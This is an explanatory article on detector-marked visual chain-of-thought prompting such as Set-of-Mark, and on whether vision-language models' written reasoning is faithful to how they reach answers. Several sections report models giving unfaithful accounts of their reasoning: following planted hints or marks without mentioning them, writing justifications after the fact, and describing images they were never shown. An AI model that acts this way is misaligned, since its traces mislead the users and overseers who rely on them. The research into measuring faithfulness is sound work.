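# Visual chain-of-thought prompting with detector-marked images, and whether the explanations are faithful to what the model saw

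## Marked images, written reasoning and what makes an explanation faithful

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text. In visual chain-of-thought prompting with detector-marked images, a separate model, the detector, first finds the objects in a picture. A short program then marks each one, usually with a number and a box or coloured outline. The vision-language model receives the marked image with an instruction to reason step by step about the numbered objects before it answers. The best-known version is Set-of-Mark prompting. *Visual Prompting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) groups it with other visual prompts, including red circles, arrows and scribbles.

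The marks are there for grounding, which means linking words to the correct image regions. Once a cup is marked with the number 1, "object 1" can only mean that cup. Before its answer, the model writes a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that refers to the numbered regions and so looks like a record of what the model saw. Such a record would help an engineer find the source of an error, or a doctor decide whether to trust a reading of a scan. Researchers call a trace faithful when it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, which a right answer does not guarantee.

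### From pixels to sentences

A typical vision-language model has three parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a widely used family of open models, lists a vision encoder, a small connecting network called a merger, and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each. The merger compresses neighbouring vectors, four at a time in Qwen3-VL, into one visual token. (A token is the unit in which a language model works; in text it is usually a word or a piece of one.)

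*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, a Google model, splits an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches (64 by 64), then averages them down to 256 visual tokens (16 by 16). Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide, which is large enough to contain a drawn numeral, the rim of a cup and a bit of tabletop.

In Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, the image vectors go into the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it. The language model then writes its reply one token at a time. For each new token, an operation called attention computes weights over everything that came before (visual tokens, the prompt and the reply so far) and mixes their contents in proportion to those weights. Attention gives the model access to the image at every step, but nothing forces the model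 to put weight on the visual tokens. A sentence about a cup may draw on the visual tokens that cover the cup, on words already in the trace, or on what the model learned in training about the things people keep next to laptops.

Designs differ. In MOSS-VL, for example, visual tokens never join the text sequence, and the language model accesses them through only 12 of its 48 layers, according to the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026). But most models encode the image only once, at the start, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a fundamental limitation in *From Perception to Cognition*. They argue that this often lets the final answer diverge from the visual facts, especially in long chains of reasoning. Some newer models can zoom in on a region midway through a reasoning trace, which adds new visual tokens.

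The encoder processes the marks as pixels, like the rest of the image. It handles a "1" that a program has drawn over a cup the same way as a "1" that the manufacturer printed on the cup, so the model has only the prompt and its training to distinguish them.

*Grounding DINO* (2023) describes a detector that takes an image and some text and returns boxes, each paired with the noun phrase that fits it. The more recent SAM 3, from Meta, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask (the exact set of pixels) and a separate identity for every matching object. It scores each candidate by multiplying the probability that the image contains any such object by the probability that this candidate is one. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) restricts the text to simple noun phrases and notes that the model is not meant for queries that need reasoning. So a detector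 can find the cups and the laptop, but the vision-language model has to work out which cup is left of the laptop.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

The step-by-step part of the method comes from work on text. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. When they put eight worked examples in the prompt, a large model wrote its own steps for new questions and got many more of them right. Researchers soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could replace the examples, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long traces without such an instruction.

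Wei and colleagues also suggested that a chain of thought offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", and the appeal of visual traces rests on the same hope. But they acknowledged that a full account of the computations behind an answer remained an open question. They read 50 traces in which LaMDA, an early Google model, had reached the right answer, and found the reasoning logically and mathematically correct in all but two. This is good evidence that the written reasoning was sound, but it does not establish that LaMDA reached its answers that way.

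### Four objects on a table

A small invented example helps to keep the possibilities apart. A photograph shows a table. From left to right stand a blue cup, an open laptop and a white cup, with a phone lying in front of them. A detector has found all four, and the marks read 1 for the blue cup, 2 for the laptop, 3 for the white cup and 4 for the phone. The question is which object is the cup to the left of the laptop. The model writes:

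> Object 2 is a laptop. Objects 1 and 3 are cups. Object 1 is to the left of the laptop and object 3 is to its right. The answer is 1.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and most later work uses this definition. They contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The trace about the cups is highly plausible. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case if a judge relied on a program's explanation of why a defendant is likely to reoffend, because the judge would have no reason to doubt it.

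The remaining property is accuracy to the image, meaning whether a sentence is true of the picture. It applies only to perception steps, which are sentences that state something visible. "Object 1 is to the left of the laptop" is a perception step, while "The answer is 1" is an inference from earlier steps.

Papers in this field use "faithfulness" in different senses, which can mislead readers. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, use "visual faithfulness" to mean accuracy to the image, and label a perception step "unfaithful" when it contains a wrong visual detail. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) treats descriptions of absent objects as a symptom of "unfaithful reasoning", which conflates accuracy to the image with faithfulness of the reasoning. *VFaith* (2025) examines whether the reasoning reflects the input image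 or patterns memorised in training. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, start from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, but score "visual faithfulness" by whether the image crops in a trace are relevant to the answer and sufficient to reach it. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) separates faithful perception of the evidence from faithful use of it. A paper that reports a gain in "visual faithfulness" may therefore have shown only that a model makes fewer false statements about pictures, which is useful but doesn't explain why the model answers as it does.

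### Three ways the trace can fail

Suppose the trace also contained the false sentence "Object 1 is a white cup", but the answer was still right. Uppaal and colleagues show real cases in which a model reached the correct answer through steps that did not match the image, and others in which accurate steps were followed by a wrong answer. The false sentence may still be faithful. If the model internally represented the cup as white and used that to find its answer, the trace correctly describes a process that contained a mistake.

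Even if every sentence in the trace above is true, the model might have answered 1 wherever the cups were, because the object with the lowest number was usually the right answer in its training data. The comparison of left and right would then describe the image accurately but have played no part in the answer.

Or suppose the drawing program made the box around object 1 a little thicker than the others, and the model would have picked 3 if all four boxes had been equal. The thickness then determined the answer, but the trace doesn't mention it. The sentences about position may also have affected the answer, so the problem is the omission and not necessarily idle reasoning.

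Anyone who has the photograph can catch the white cup error. Readers can't detect the other two failures from the text, because a faithful model would produce exactly the same text. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human readers rate plausibility instead. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system decides.

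The order of the text also doesn't show whether the answer came from the steps before it, because the model has the image and the question available the whole time. Uppaal and colleagues draw two routes from the model's internal features to the answer, one through the written chain and one that bypasses it, leaving the chain as a justification after the fact.

*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models described images they were asked about but had not been given, and that these descriptions were not noticeably different from those written with an image present. Because the output alone does not reveal whether an answer used the image, *Mirage Probes* (2026) runs each question with and without the image and compares the replies. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites work on a different failure, "seeing but lying", in which models score high on perception but low on faithfulness.

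### Two tests from text-only models

Testing whether an explanation is faithful takes an experiment, and researchers developed the two main kinds on text models before anyone applied them to marked images. In the first, the experimenter adds a cue, a mark or sentence that suggests one answer without changing the evidence, and checks the reasoning trace for acknowledgment, an explicit mention of the cue. In the second, called an intervention, the experimenter edits the trace and checks whether the answer changes.

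Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted cue in 2023. They biased the worked examples in a prompt, for instance by arranging the answer options in a telltale pattern. The models' answers followed the bias, and the traces gave other reasons without mentioning it. This is the thick box in textual form. (The image version exists too: Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, show a model calling a purple polygon red after they added marks that endorsed red, with no word about the marks.)

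In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also had another model insert a mistake into one step and let the reasoning continue from there. In one algebra problem, the correct calculation was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. After the inserted mistake changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. At least on this problem, the written steps affected its answer.

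The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions. On the easiest of these, the model scored 96% with or without a trace, so the trace was of little use. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the extra text helps only by giving the model more computing time, and whether its exact wording carries hidden information. Replacing the reasoning with strings of dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. These results are evidence against both explanations.

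They acknowledged that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning, so each test can only rule out one kind of failure. Later work has examined what happens inside models, and its results are consistent with theirs. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) finds that on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the answer can be read from a reasoning model's internal activity well before it appears in the text, though this depends on how hard the task is for the model. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) finds that a model's answer is often fixed in a single step, and the remaining steps leave its probability unchanged. If this carries over to images, the written reasoning for an easy question like "which cup is left of the laptop" is likely to have no effect on the answer.

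Reasoning models, which are trained to think at length in writing, also often fail to mention planted cues that change their answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace is not a sign of a more faithful explanation.

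Young then ran hints of the same six kinds on 12 open models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. The standard matters a good deal, since two automatic graders gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% for the same 10,276 answers. The kind of hint matters more. Models acknowledged a claim about their own previous answer 35.5% of the time and a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time. Because these rates depend on the model, the hint and the grader, it would be a mistake to apply them to a different setting, such as numbered boxes on a photograph.

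Researchers also dispute what an omission proves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that any short text must leave out most of what happens in a network, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete but still faithful in what it includes. They sampled many traces per question to see whether any mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts, one small model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning a hint attributed to a Stanford professor at least once. Extra attempts barely helped when the hint was black squares next to the suggested option, the closest thing in their study to a drawn mark. By their own reasoning, that omission looks more like unfaithfulness than brevity. Yet when they replaced the whole trace with three dots, one model changed its answer in up to 60% of the black-square cases that the hint test had flagged, so the trace was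 affecting the answer in those cases even though it never mentioned the squares. In the table example, this would be a thick box that leads the model to write about object 1 first, followed by true sentences about object 1 that produce the answer.

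## How a detector-marked prompt is built

Set-of-Mark prompting began as a way around a weakness of GPT-4V, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4V could describe a photograph in detail but could hardly give correct coordinates for a dog in it. In *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) drew a number on every object in advance so that the model could reply with a number instead of coordinates.

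In their notation, a vision-language model F takes an image I and a text T and returns a text:

output = F(I, T)

Set-of-Mark prompting replaces the image with a marked copy and leaves everything else alone:

output = F(SoM(I), T)

The model needs no further training, so the method also works on commercial models that outsiders can't modify. Yang and colleagues require the regions in the marked copy to be meaningful, such as whole objects, and the marks to be "speakable", meaning the model can read them and write them in its reply. A red circle around a cup may draw attention to the cup, but it doesn't give the model a label for the cup to use in its reply.

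### Cutting up the image and placing the numbers

A segmentation model first divides the image into K regions and returns a mask for each. For the photograph of the table, K is 4. Yang and colleagues used several segmentation models because some give precise outlines, some recognise objects outside a fixed list of categories, and some can pick out parts of objects. The user can give the laptop one number or number its screen and keyboard separately. For the task of matching phrases in a caption to regions, the researchers first used the detector Grounding DINO to propose boxes, then removed redundant boxes with a confidence threshold of 0.27 and used the segmentation model SAM to turn each remaining box into a mask.

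The next step is to choose the type of mark. Numbers and letters take up little space, and GPT-4V could already read text in images. Boxes and mask outlines can accompany them. The right choice depends on the picture, since numbers would clash with a page of arithmetic and letters would clash with a screenshot of a document. Yang and colleagues left this decision to the user.

Such details affect a model's accuracy. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave nine vision-language models pictures with marked points and asked, for example, which of two points was closer to the camera. They redrew the markers in 16 styles, and changing only the style shifted accuracy by up to 21%. In the distance task, marker size and label position generally mattered more than colour or shape, and no style was best for every model. These markers were single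 points without a detector's outlines, so the effect may be larger or smaller for Set-of-Mark images, but there is little reason to think it would be absent.

The obvious place for a number is the centre of its region, and this often fails. An open laptop seen from the side has the shape of an L, so the average position of its pixels lies in the gap between screen and keyboard, where another object may be visible. Two overlapping objects can also have nearly the same centre. Yang and colleagues place the numbers with a short algorithm:

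1. Sort the masks by area, smallest first.
2. Take the next mask in the list and remove every pixel that also belongs to a smaller mask.
3. For each pixel that remains, compute the distance to the nearest edge of the remaining area. (This operation is called a distance transform.)
4. Put the number at the pixel where that distance is greatest, and return to step 2.

Suppose the segmentation model has returned a laptop and its screen as separate regions. The program numbers the screen first because it is smaller, placing the number in the middle of the display. It then removes the screen's pixels from the laptop's mask and puts the laptop's number on what remains, which is mostly keyboard. If a region is so small that a number would cover it, the program puts the number just outside. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4V could still match the number to the region.

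In *Graph-of-Mark*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) also draw the relations between objects. Their program compares the centres of two boxes. If the vertical offset is at least as large as the horizontal one and exceeds 20 pixels, the relation is "above" or "below". Otherwise, a large enough horizontal offset makes it "left of" or "right of". A separate model estimates depth, which the program uses to assign "in front of" and "behind". The program draws each relation as an arrow, with or without a label, and shifts colliding marks in small steps until none overlap. On the photograph of the table, an arrow from 1 to 2 could be labelled "left of", so the model would only have to read the answer.

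### The words that go with the picture

The marked image can go to the model with an ordinary question, which Yang and colleagues call a plain text prompt. "Which object is the cup to the left of the laptop?" contains no marks, so the model has to supply the numbers itself. An interleaved text prompt puts marks into the question, as in "Is 1 to the left of 2?" This makes clear which cup the user means. But because the question already contains 1 and 2, their appearance in the reply is weaker evidence that the model found them in the image.

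After the reply, a program can trace the model's words back to pixels. For each region k, the drawing program has a record of the mask, r_k, and the mark it put there, m_k. If the reply describes that mark in some words, text_k, the result is a triple:

⟨r_k, m_k, text_k⟩

In the example, one triple consists of the mask of the blue cup, the number 1 and the words "blue cup". Software could highlight the cup when a reader clicks on "object 1". The drawing program records which mask each mark belongs to, so that link is reliable even when the mask is poor. The model supplies the link between the mark and the words, which can be wrong.

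The prompts that Yang and colleagues print are short and don't ask for reasoning. One tells GPT-4V that every object has "a bright numeric ID at the center" and asks which IDs fit a description. To get a reasoning trace, the user has to add steps for the model to follow. Mitra and colleagues had proposed such steps for unmarked images, under the name compositional chain-of-thought. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) reproduces the method in two prompts. The first asks the model to list the objects relevant to the question, with their attributes and relationships. The second supplies this list and the image and asks for the answer.

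Marks fit well into such a scheme because they give every object on the list an unambiguous name. Starting with the list may also help the model use the marks. According to Zhang and colleagues, models that saw few marked images in training may ignore or misread the marks. The developers of SoM-LLaVA tried to strengthen the connection between marks and objects by having the model list and describe all marked items one by one.

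A structured prompt for the table photograph might look like the example below, which does not come from a published study.

> Every object in this image has an outline and a number.
> First, list all the numbers you can see.
> Second, say what each numbered object is, and describe its colour and position.
> Third, state how the objects that matter to the question are arranged, using their numbers.
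> Finally, answer with one number. If the object you need has no number, say so.
> Question: Which object is the cup to the left of the laptop?

A plausible trace, also invented, would be:

> The numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4.
> 1 is a blue cup at the left. 2 is an open laptop. 3 is a white cup at the right. 4 is a phone, which lies in front of the other objects.
> 1 and 3 are cups. 1 is to the left of 2, and 3 is to the right of 2.
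> Answer: 1.

This structure lets a checker verify more of the response, since nearly every sentence is a perception step that can be compared with the photograph. The opening list would show if the model had overlooked a number. The model also needs permission to report a missing number. If the detector had missed the blue cup, the white cup would be the only cup with a number, and a prompt that required a number would push the model towards answering 3.

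### Marks drawn in stages

In the illustration, all the marks are in place before the model generates any text. Two published methods let the model influence what gets drawn.

In *DetToolChain* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4V and Google's Gemini 12 tools for locating objects. Eight alter the image by splitting it, enlarging part of it, or drawing a ruler, a compass, boxes, centre points, outlines or lines between objects. The other four are text prompts with questions such as which objects are likely to occur together or whether the model's boxes are right. The method uses no outside detector, so the boxes it draws are the model's own guesses. Wu and colleagues object that Set-of-Mark prompting only requires the model to choose among regions that another system has already found, which they don't count as detection.

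In each round, the model writes a thought and either calls a tool or gives its final answer. If it calls a tool, a program adds the output to the conversation. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the model has to locate a ship that lies at an angle. The model first retrieves advice on tilted objects and estimates an upright box. It then calls the compass tool, reads an angle of 165 degrees from the lines drawn over the image, and works out the corners of a tilted box. After a program draws candidate boxes, the model picks the second one as the best fit.

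The main result is for 17 categories in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, that the competing detectors had not trained on. The measure is average precision at 50% overlap (AP50), which rises when a system finds more of the objects and falls when it draws false boxes. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. GPT-4V scored 2.3 without the toolkit and 65.8 with it, compared with 43.1 for the best earlier detector. The abstract gives the lead as 21.5 points, but the scores in the results table differ by 22.7. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4V had seen those categories in training.

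In a smaller comparison, on images that contained a single object, changing the image helped GPT-4V locate the object far more than telling it to work step by step. The average overlap between its box and the true one was 0.23 with neither, 0.25 with the step-by-step instruction alone, 0.52 with a ruler drawn on the image, and 0.78 with the full toolkit.

*UnAC* (Wang and Fu, 2026) stays closer to Set-of-Mark prompting, since outside software makes the marks. The name stands for understanding, abstracting and checking. The model first reads the question and works out what it needs from the image. A segmentation model then marks any objects it needs, and a text recogniser marks any words or symbols. Next, the model describes the whole image and, using the marks, the regions most relevant to the question. Finally, it breaks the question into smaller ones, answers them, and checks the answers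 one at a time, taking into account the earlier questions and their corrected answers.

On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, the method raised GPT-4V's accuracy from 50.7% to 57.6%. The paper reports this 6.9-point gain as 4.9 points, which matches the gain over a version without the checking stage (52.7%). By that comparison, the marks and descriptions together added 2 points and the step-by-step checks added the rest. With a single request to check the answer for errors, accuracy reached only 53.4%. Wang and Fu also sorted the corrected answers by type of error and credited the visual prompts with about 58% of the corrections, which is hard to reconcile with the 2-point gain before checking.

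They also found that the choice of what to mark matters. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the full method scored 56.6%, against 53.2% for the model alone. When they applied both segmentation and text recognition to every image regardless of the question, the score was 54.4%. They suggest that marks all over an image can draw the model to the wrong regions. Frisoni and colleagues likewise keep only the objects relevant to the question, when there are any. This is sensible, but it means that some of the answering happens before the final reasoning begins. If only the cups and the laptop are numbered, the phone has already been ruled out, and the trace doesn't have to explain why.

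### When the model chooses the region

In *Visual CoT*, Shao, Zong and colleagues (2024) trained a model, VisCoT, to answer in two turns without a detector or marks. In the first turn, the model receives the image and the question and returns the coordinates of the region that would help most. A program crops a square around that region. The square is at least as large as the vision encoder's input, and the program shifts it inwards if it would extend past the edge of the image. The same encoder turns the crop into a second set of visual tokens, and the model answers with both sets available.

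A model can only learn this from examples with boxes, which most existing question collections lacked. Shao and colleagues assembled 438,000 question-answer pairs from 12 datasets, including scanned receipts, charts, bird photographs and everyday scenes, and gave each pair a box around the region that holds the answer. The box covers 13.2% of the image on average. About 98,000 pairs also have reasoning steps, which GPT-4 generated from existing annotations.

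Unlike the trace about the cups, those steps form a plan without describing what the picture shows. When the question is which appliance stands to the right of a cabinet, the steps are to find the cabinet, observe the area to its right, look for an appliance there, and determine its name. The answer is a microwave, but the same steps would fit equally well if it were a toaster. A model that imitated them would produce reasoning that nobody could check against the image.

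The crop affects the answers. Shao and colleagues gave VisCoT different boxes and had ChatGPT score its answers from 0 to 1. Across the 12 datasets, the average score was 0.752 with the correct boxes, 0.550 with the model's own boxes, 0.453 with random boxes and 0.443 with no crop. This is evidence that the model uses the content of the crop, at least on average. On the bird photographs, however, random boxes scored higher (0.683) than correct ones (0.577).

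Unlike VisCoT, which receives new visual tokens when it names a region, a model given a marked image through Set-of-Mark prompting receives none when it writes "object 3". This difference matters when reading a trace.

Some models write box coordinates as they reason. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) instructs the model to follow each important phrase with the coordinates of a box, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A reader can then find that place in the image. But the model writes both the phrase and the coordinates, and neither is based on a detector's mask.

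### Why marks should help

Yang and colleagues argue that long strings of coordinates are poorly suited to a language model as text and don't use the spatial understanding of its vision components. With marks, the model only has to choose from a short list. To them, GPT-4V's skill at this was "still mysterious". Two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, could hardly interpret the marks. Yang and colleagues guessed that scale played a part, and that GPT-4V had learned from figures and charts whose labels point to parts of a picture. Small open models have since caught up to some extent, and Frisoni and colleagues report that models with 11 billion parameters or fewer can benefit from drawn marks.

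Wu and colleagues give the related reason that models are bad at matching coordinates in text to places in an image, so a ruler drawn on the image lets them read off a position instead of estimating it. Wang and Fu say marks help because the model inspects the image part by part and misses fewer details. Shao and colleagues say encoders shrink large images, so small print may become unreadable unless the model gets a crop.

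These reasons suggest that links between words and regions will be more accurate, but they would apply equally to a model that answered first and made up its explanation afterwards.

### Where errors enter

Some errors occur in the detector, before the vision-language model receives the image. *RelateAnything* (2026) studies systems that predict relations between objects, such as "dog looking at cow". On one collection of photographs, a standard detector found both objects in only 69.6% of the annotated pairs, and no improvement to the later stages could recover the rest. Missed detections affect a vision-language model slightly less, because the unmarked object is still visible in the picture. The model can describe an unmarked cup in words, but it can't cite a mark for it.

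*Embodied Scene Understanding for Vision Language Models via MetaVQA* (2025), which applies the placement algorithm of Yang and colleagues to street scenes, treats detection as a mostly solved problem. That may be reasonable there, since its boxes come from a simulator or from 3D boxes supplied with the driving dataset, but the assumption is riskier elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues replaced their segmentation model's masks with correct ones made by people, the average overlap between the region GPT-4V chose and the true one rose by 14.5 points. GPT-4V's task was the same, so the lower score came from the model-made masks. *SeeGround* (2024), which uses marks to find objects in 3D scenes, also lists missed objects and misaligned boxes as errors that carry through every later step.

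Labels can cause errors even when the masks are right. In one photograph, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4V which number was the person, and it gave the number of the backpack on the person's upper body. In another, the number for a stretch of grass was on somebody standing in front of it. Markers can also obscure very small objects, according to *SeeGround*. The number can be moved outside the region, but in a crowded scene it may then end up on a neighbouring object.

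The model can also misread correct marks. In *GPTNT* (2026), pairs of models cooperate in a video game to defuse a bomb. One model sees the bomb with labels over its buttons and wires, and must name the label of the part to operate. Among the open models, InternVL 3.5 named nonexistent labels in 28.4% of its attempted actions and Qwen3.5 in 11.4%. Three commercial models almost never made this mistake. The open models also sometimes mistook the labels for part of the bomb's controls, although their instructions explained the labels at length. Yang and colleagues foresaw this danger for pictures full of numbers.

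### What a cited mark proves

Suppose the question had been which cup is white, and the model's trace was "Object 3 is a white cup. The answer is 3." The number refers to the third mask because the drawing program put it there, and it would do so even if the model had picked 3 at random. For the model to have relied on region 3, the pixels inside it must have influenced the answer, so that a different object in the same place could have led to a different answer. Liu and colleagues include this in their account of faithful visual reasoning, which requires "causal consistency" between the steps and the answer.

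A model can cite mark 3 correctly without using what is inside the region. An interleaved prompt may already contain the number. The model may have identified the other three objects and found the last by elimination. It may have learned that numbers in its training images usually ran from left to right, and use the numeral as a clue to position. With Graph-of-Mark's arrows, it may repeat a label that a program derived from box centres, in a sentence that sounds like its own comparison of two objects.

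A number can make a false statement look well supported. Frisoni and colleagues asked a Qwen model whether a potted plant was below an oven. With ordinary Set-of-Mark numbers on the image, the model replied that the plant, "labeled as number 16", was below the oven and to its left. The plant was actually on a counter, higher than the oven and to its right. The model may have attached the number to the wrong region or misjudged the position of the right one, and its answer doesn't show which.

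The regions in a trace may also have been added after the text was written. *VG-CoT* (2026) describes an automatic method for producing training data in which each reasoning step has boxes attached. A model receives the question, its correct answer, and information about detected objects and text in the image, and writes a step-by-step explanation. A program then picks out the nouns in that explanation, and Grounding DINO finds a box for each. The model therefore has the answer before it writes the explanation, and the final boxes are added last, even though the finished example looks like a chain of observations that leads to an answer.

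## Whether marks and written steps improve accuracy

Marks and written steps can each change a model's accuracy, and most studies test only one of them. Researchers test marks by comparing a model's answers on marked and original images, and they test written steps by comparing a prompt that asks for reasoning with one that asks only for the answer. Both tests score only the final answer, so a model can do well regardless of what its written steps contain.

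### The 2023 results for Set-of-Mark

When Yang and colleagues introduced Set-of-Mark prompting, they tested it on small samples because GPT-4V had no programming interface and their quota was limited. They entered the images into ChatGPT by hand and started a new chat for each test item.

The best-known result in "Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V" comes from RefCOCOg, a dataset in which each description picks out one object in a photograph. The test used 177 objects in 100 photographs and counted an answer as correct if its box overlapped the true box by at least half. GPT-4V got 25.7% right when it had to write the box's coordinates, and 86.4% right when it only had to name a number on a marked image.

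These were different tasks. To write a correct box, the model has to find the object and estimate its four edges. With marks, the segmentation model has already found the edges, and the vision-language model chooses from a list. In the photograph of the table, a random choice among the four numbers would be right a quarter of the time, while random coordinates would almost never be right. Some of the 60.7-point gain therefore comes from the easier answer format. A third condition, with the same boxes listed as text and nothing drawn on the image, would have shown how much the marks themselves contributed.

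GPT-4V's scores are close to those of specialist systems. Grounding DINO scored 86.1% on the same kind of task, but that figure comes from the full validation set, and chance could move a score on 177 objects by about 5 points either way. On Flickr30K, where the task is to match phrases in a caption to regions, GPT-4V scored 84.4% with numbers and masks and 89.2% when Yang and colleagues also drew boxes, a difference of about 13 correct answers in a sample of 274 phrases. Grounding DINO, which proposed the regions for this test, scored 90.5% on its own, so adding GPT-4V brought no improvement.

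The results for outlines are more favourable. The region GPT-4V chose overlapped the true one by 75.6% on average, compared with 67.2% for PolyFormer, a specialist model that Yang and colleagues ran on the same sample. With correct masks, GPT-4V's average overlap rose to 90.1%, and Yang and colleagues attributed most of the remaining failures to ambiguous or wrong annotations. So GPT-4V was good at choosing among regions in these photographs.

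### Easier answers on screenshots

Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-Primitives*, found a similar gain with newer models and collected enough detail to explain it. In each of their 994 questions, the model sees a screenshot and has to click on an element, such as the button to the right of "Save". Each question is paired with one that changes the relation, such as "left" instead of "right", so that a different element is correct. The best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, clicked inside the correct element 31% of the time.

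On 60% to 92% of the questions, depending on the model, the click landed on neither of the two elements, so most failures had little to do with telling left from right. When the click landed on one of them, it was the correct one 82% to 90% of the time for four of the seven relations, including left/right and above/below. For containment and partly hidden elements, the choice was close to random.

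Jahin and Parvez then drew marks on the two elements and asked the model to name one. Accuracy rose from 30% to 87% for GPT-5, from 22% to 57% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 10% to 52% for OS-Atlas, a model built for screenshots. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 31% to 40%, which was not statistically significant. Jahin and Parvez warn that the marked version is a different task, because the marks supply the two candidates that the model otherwise has to find.

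Guessing between two marks would be right half the time, so the 42-point gain for OS-Atlas could come almost entirely from guessing, and Claude's 40% is worse than chance. Of the four models, only GPT-5 clearly used the marks to pick out the right element. Marks also did harm where a model had little trouble before. On questions about the order of items in a list, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 81% without marks and 32.4 points lower with them.

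### The same scene with and without numbers

A fairer test keeps the form of the answer the same with and without marks. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 200 scenes for each of five tasks and drew each scene both ways. In the counting task, for example, the model sees rows of outlined shapes and must count the triangles. The marks are numbers on every shape, whatever its type, so they don't give away the answer, and the model replies with a count in both versions.

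Numbers on the shapes improved accuracy for all five models, by 6.0 to 17.5 points. The gain was about 17 points for GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-VL and 6 for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Numbers raised accuracy by 11.3 points on average, but grey shading on the same shapes added only 1.7 and grid lines lowered accuracy by 4.1, so extra structure in the picture can't explain the gain by itself. The benefit doesn't seem to vanish in large models either. Across six Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 235 billion parameters, it varied between 9.0 and 23.5 points without a steady decline.

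Chen and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous references. A model may recognise every triangle but lose track of which ones it has counted, because phrases like "the one on the left" could fit several shapes. They read two models' replies to see how each referred to the shapes. On unmarked images, 84.5% of GPT-5.4 mini's replies used vague descriptions or no clear system. Gemini numbered the shapes itself in 52.0% of its replies and worked through rows or columns in another 31.5%. When the shapes had printed numbers, 86.0% of GPT-5.4 mini's replies and all of Gemini's cited them.

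The model without a system of its own gained more from the printed one. This fits the idea that the written list of numbered shapes helped the model count, and it is some of the better evidence that marks affect the reasoning as well as the answer. But the two models differ in many other ways, and neither the replies nor the scores show whether a different list would have changed the count.

In another task from the same study, models had to put several clocks in order of time, and Chen and colleagues also checked an intermediate step, the time each reply gave for each clock. With numerals added to the dials, the share of Gemini's readings within five minutes of the truth rose from 58.2% to 82.5%. GPT-5.4 mini was about 90% accurate even without numerals when it gave a time, but it skipped 34% of the clocks without numerals and 12% with them. On the whole task, average accuracy was 23.9%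 when the dials were blank and 38.0% when they had a full set of numerals. Adding only two numerals brought it to 25.3%, and adding four brought it to 31.8%. Clock numerals mark a scale rather than label objects, so this result is less directly relevant to detector marks than the counting result.

All these marks were perfect because the program that drew the shapes had their exact positions. A detector on a cluttered photograph would miss some objects and mark others twice. In a small test on street maps, Chen and colleagues let an agent based on GPT-5.5 decide whether to draw marks and which kind. On the 41 tasks where it chose to draw numbers, its score rose from 63.7% to 70.1%.

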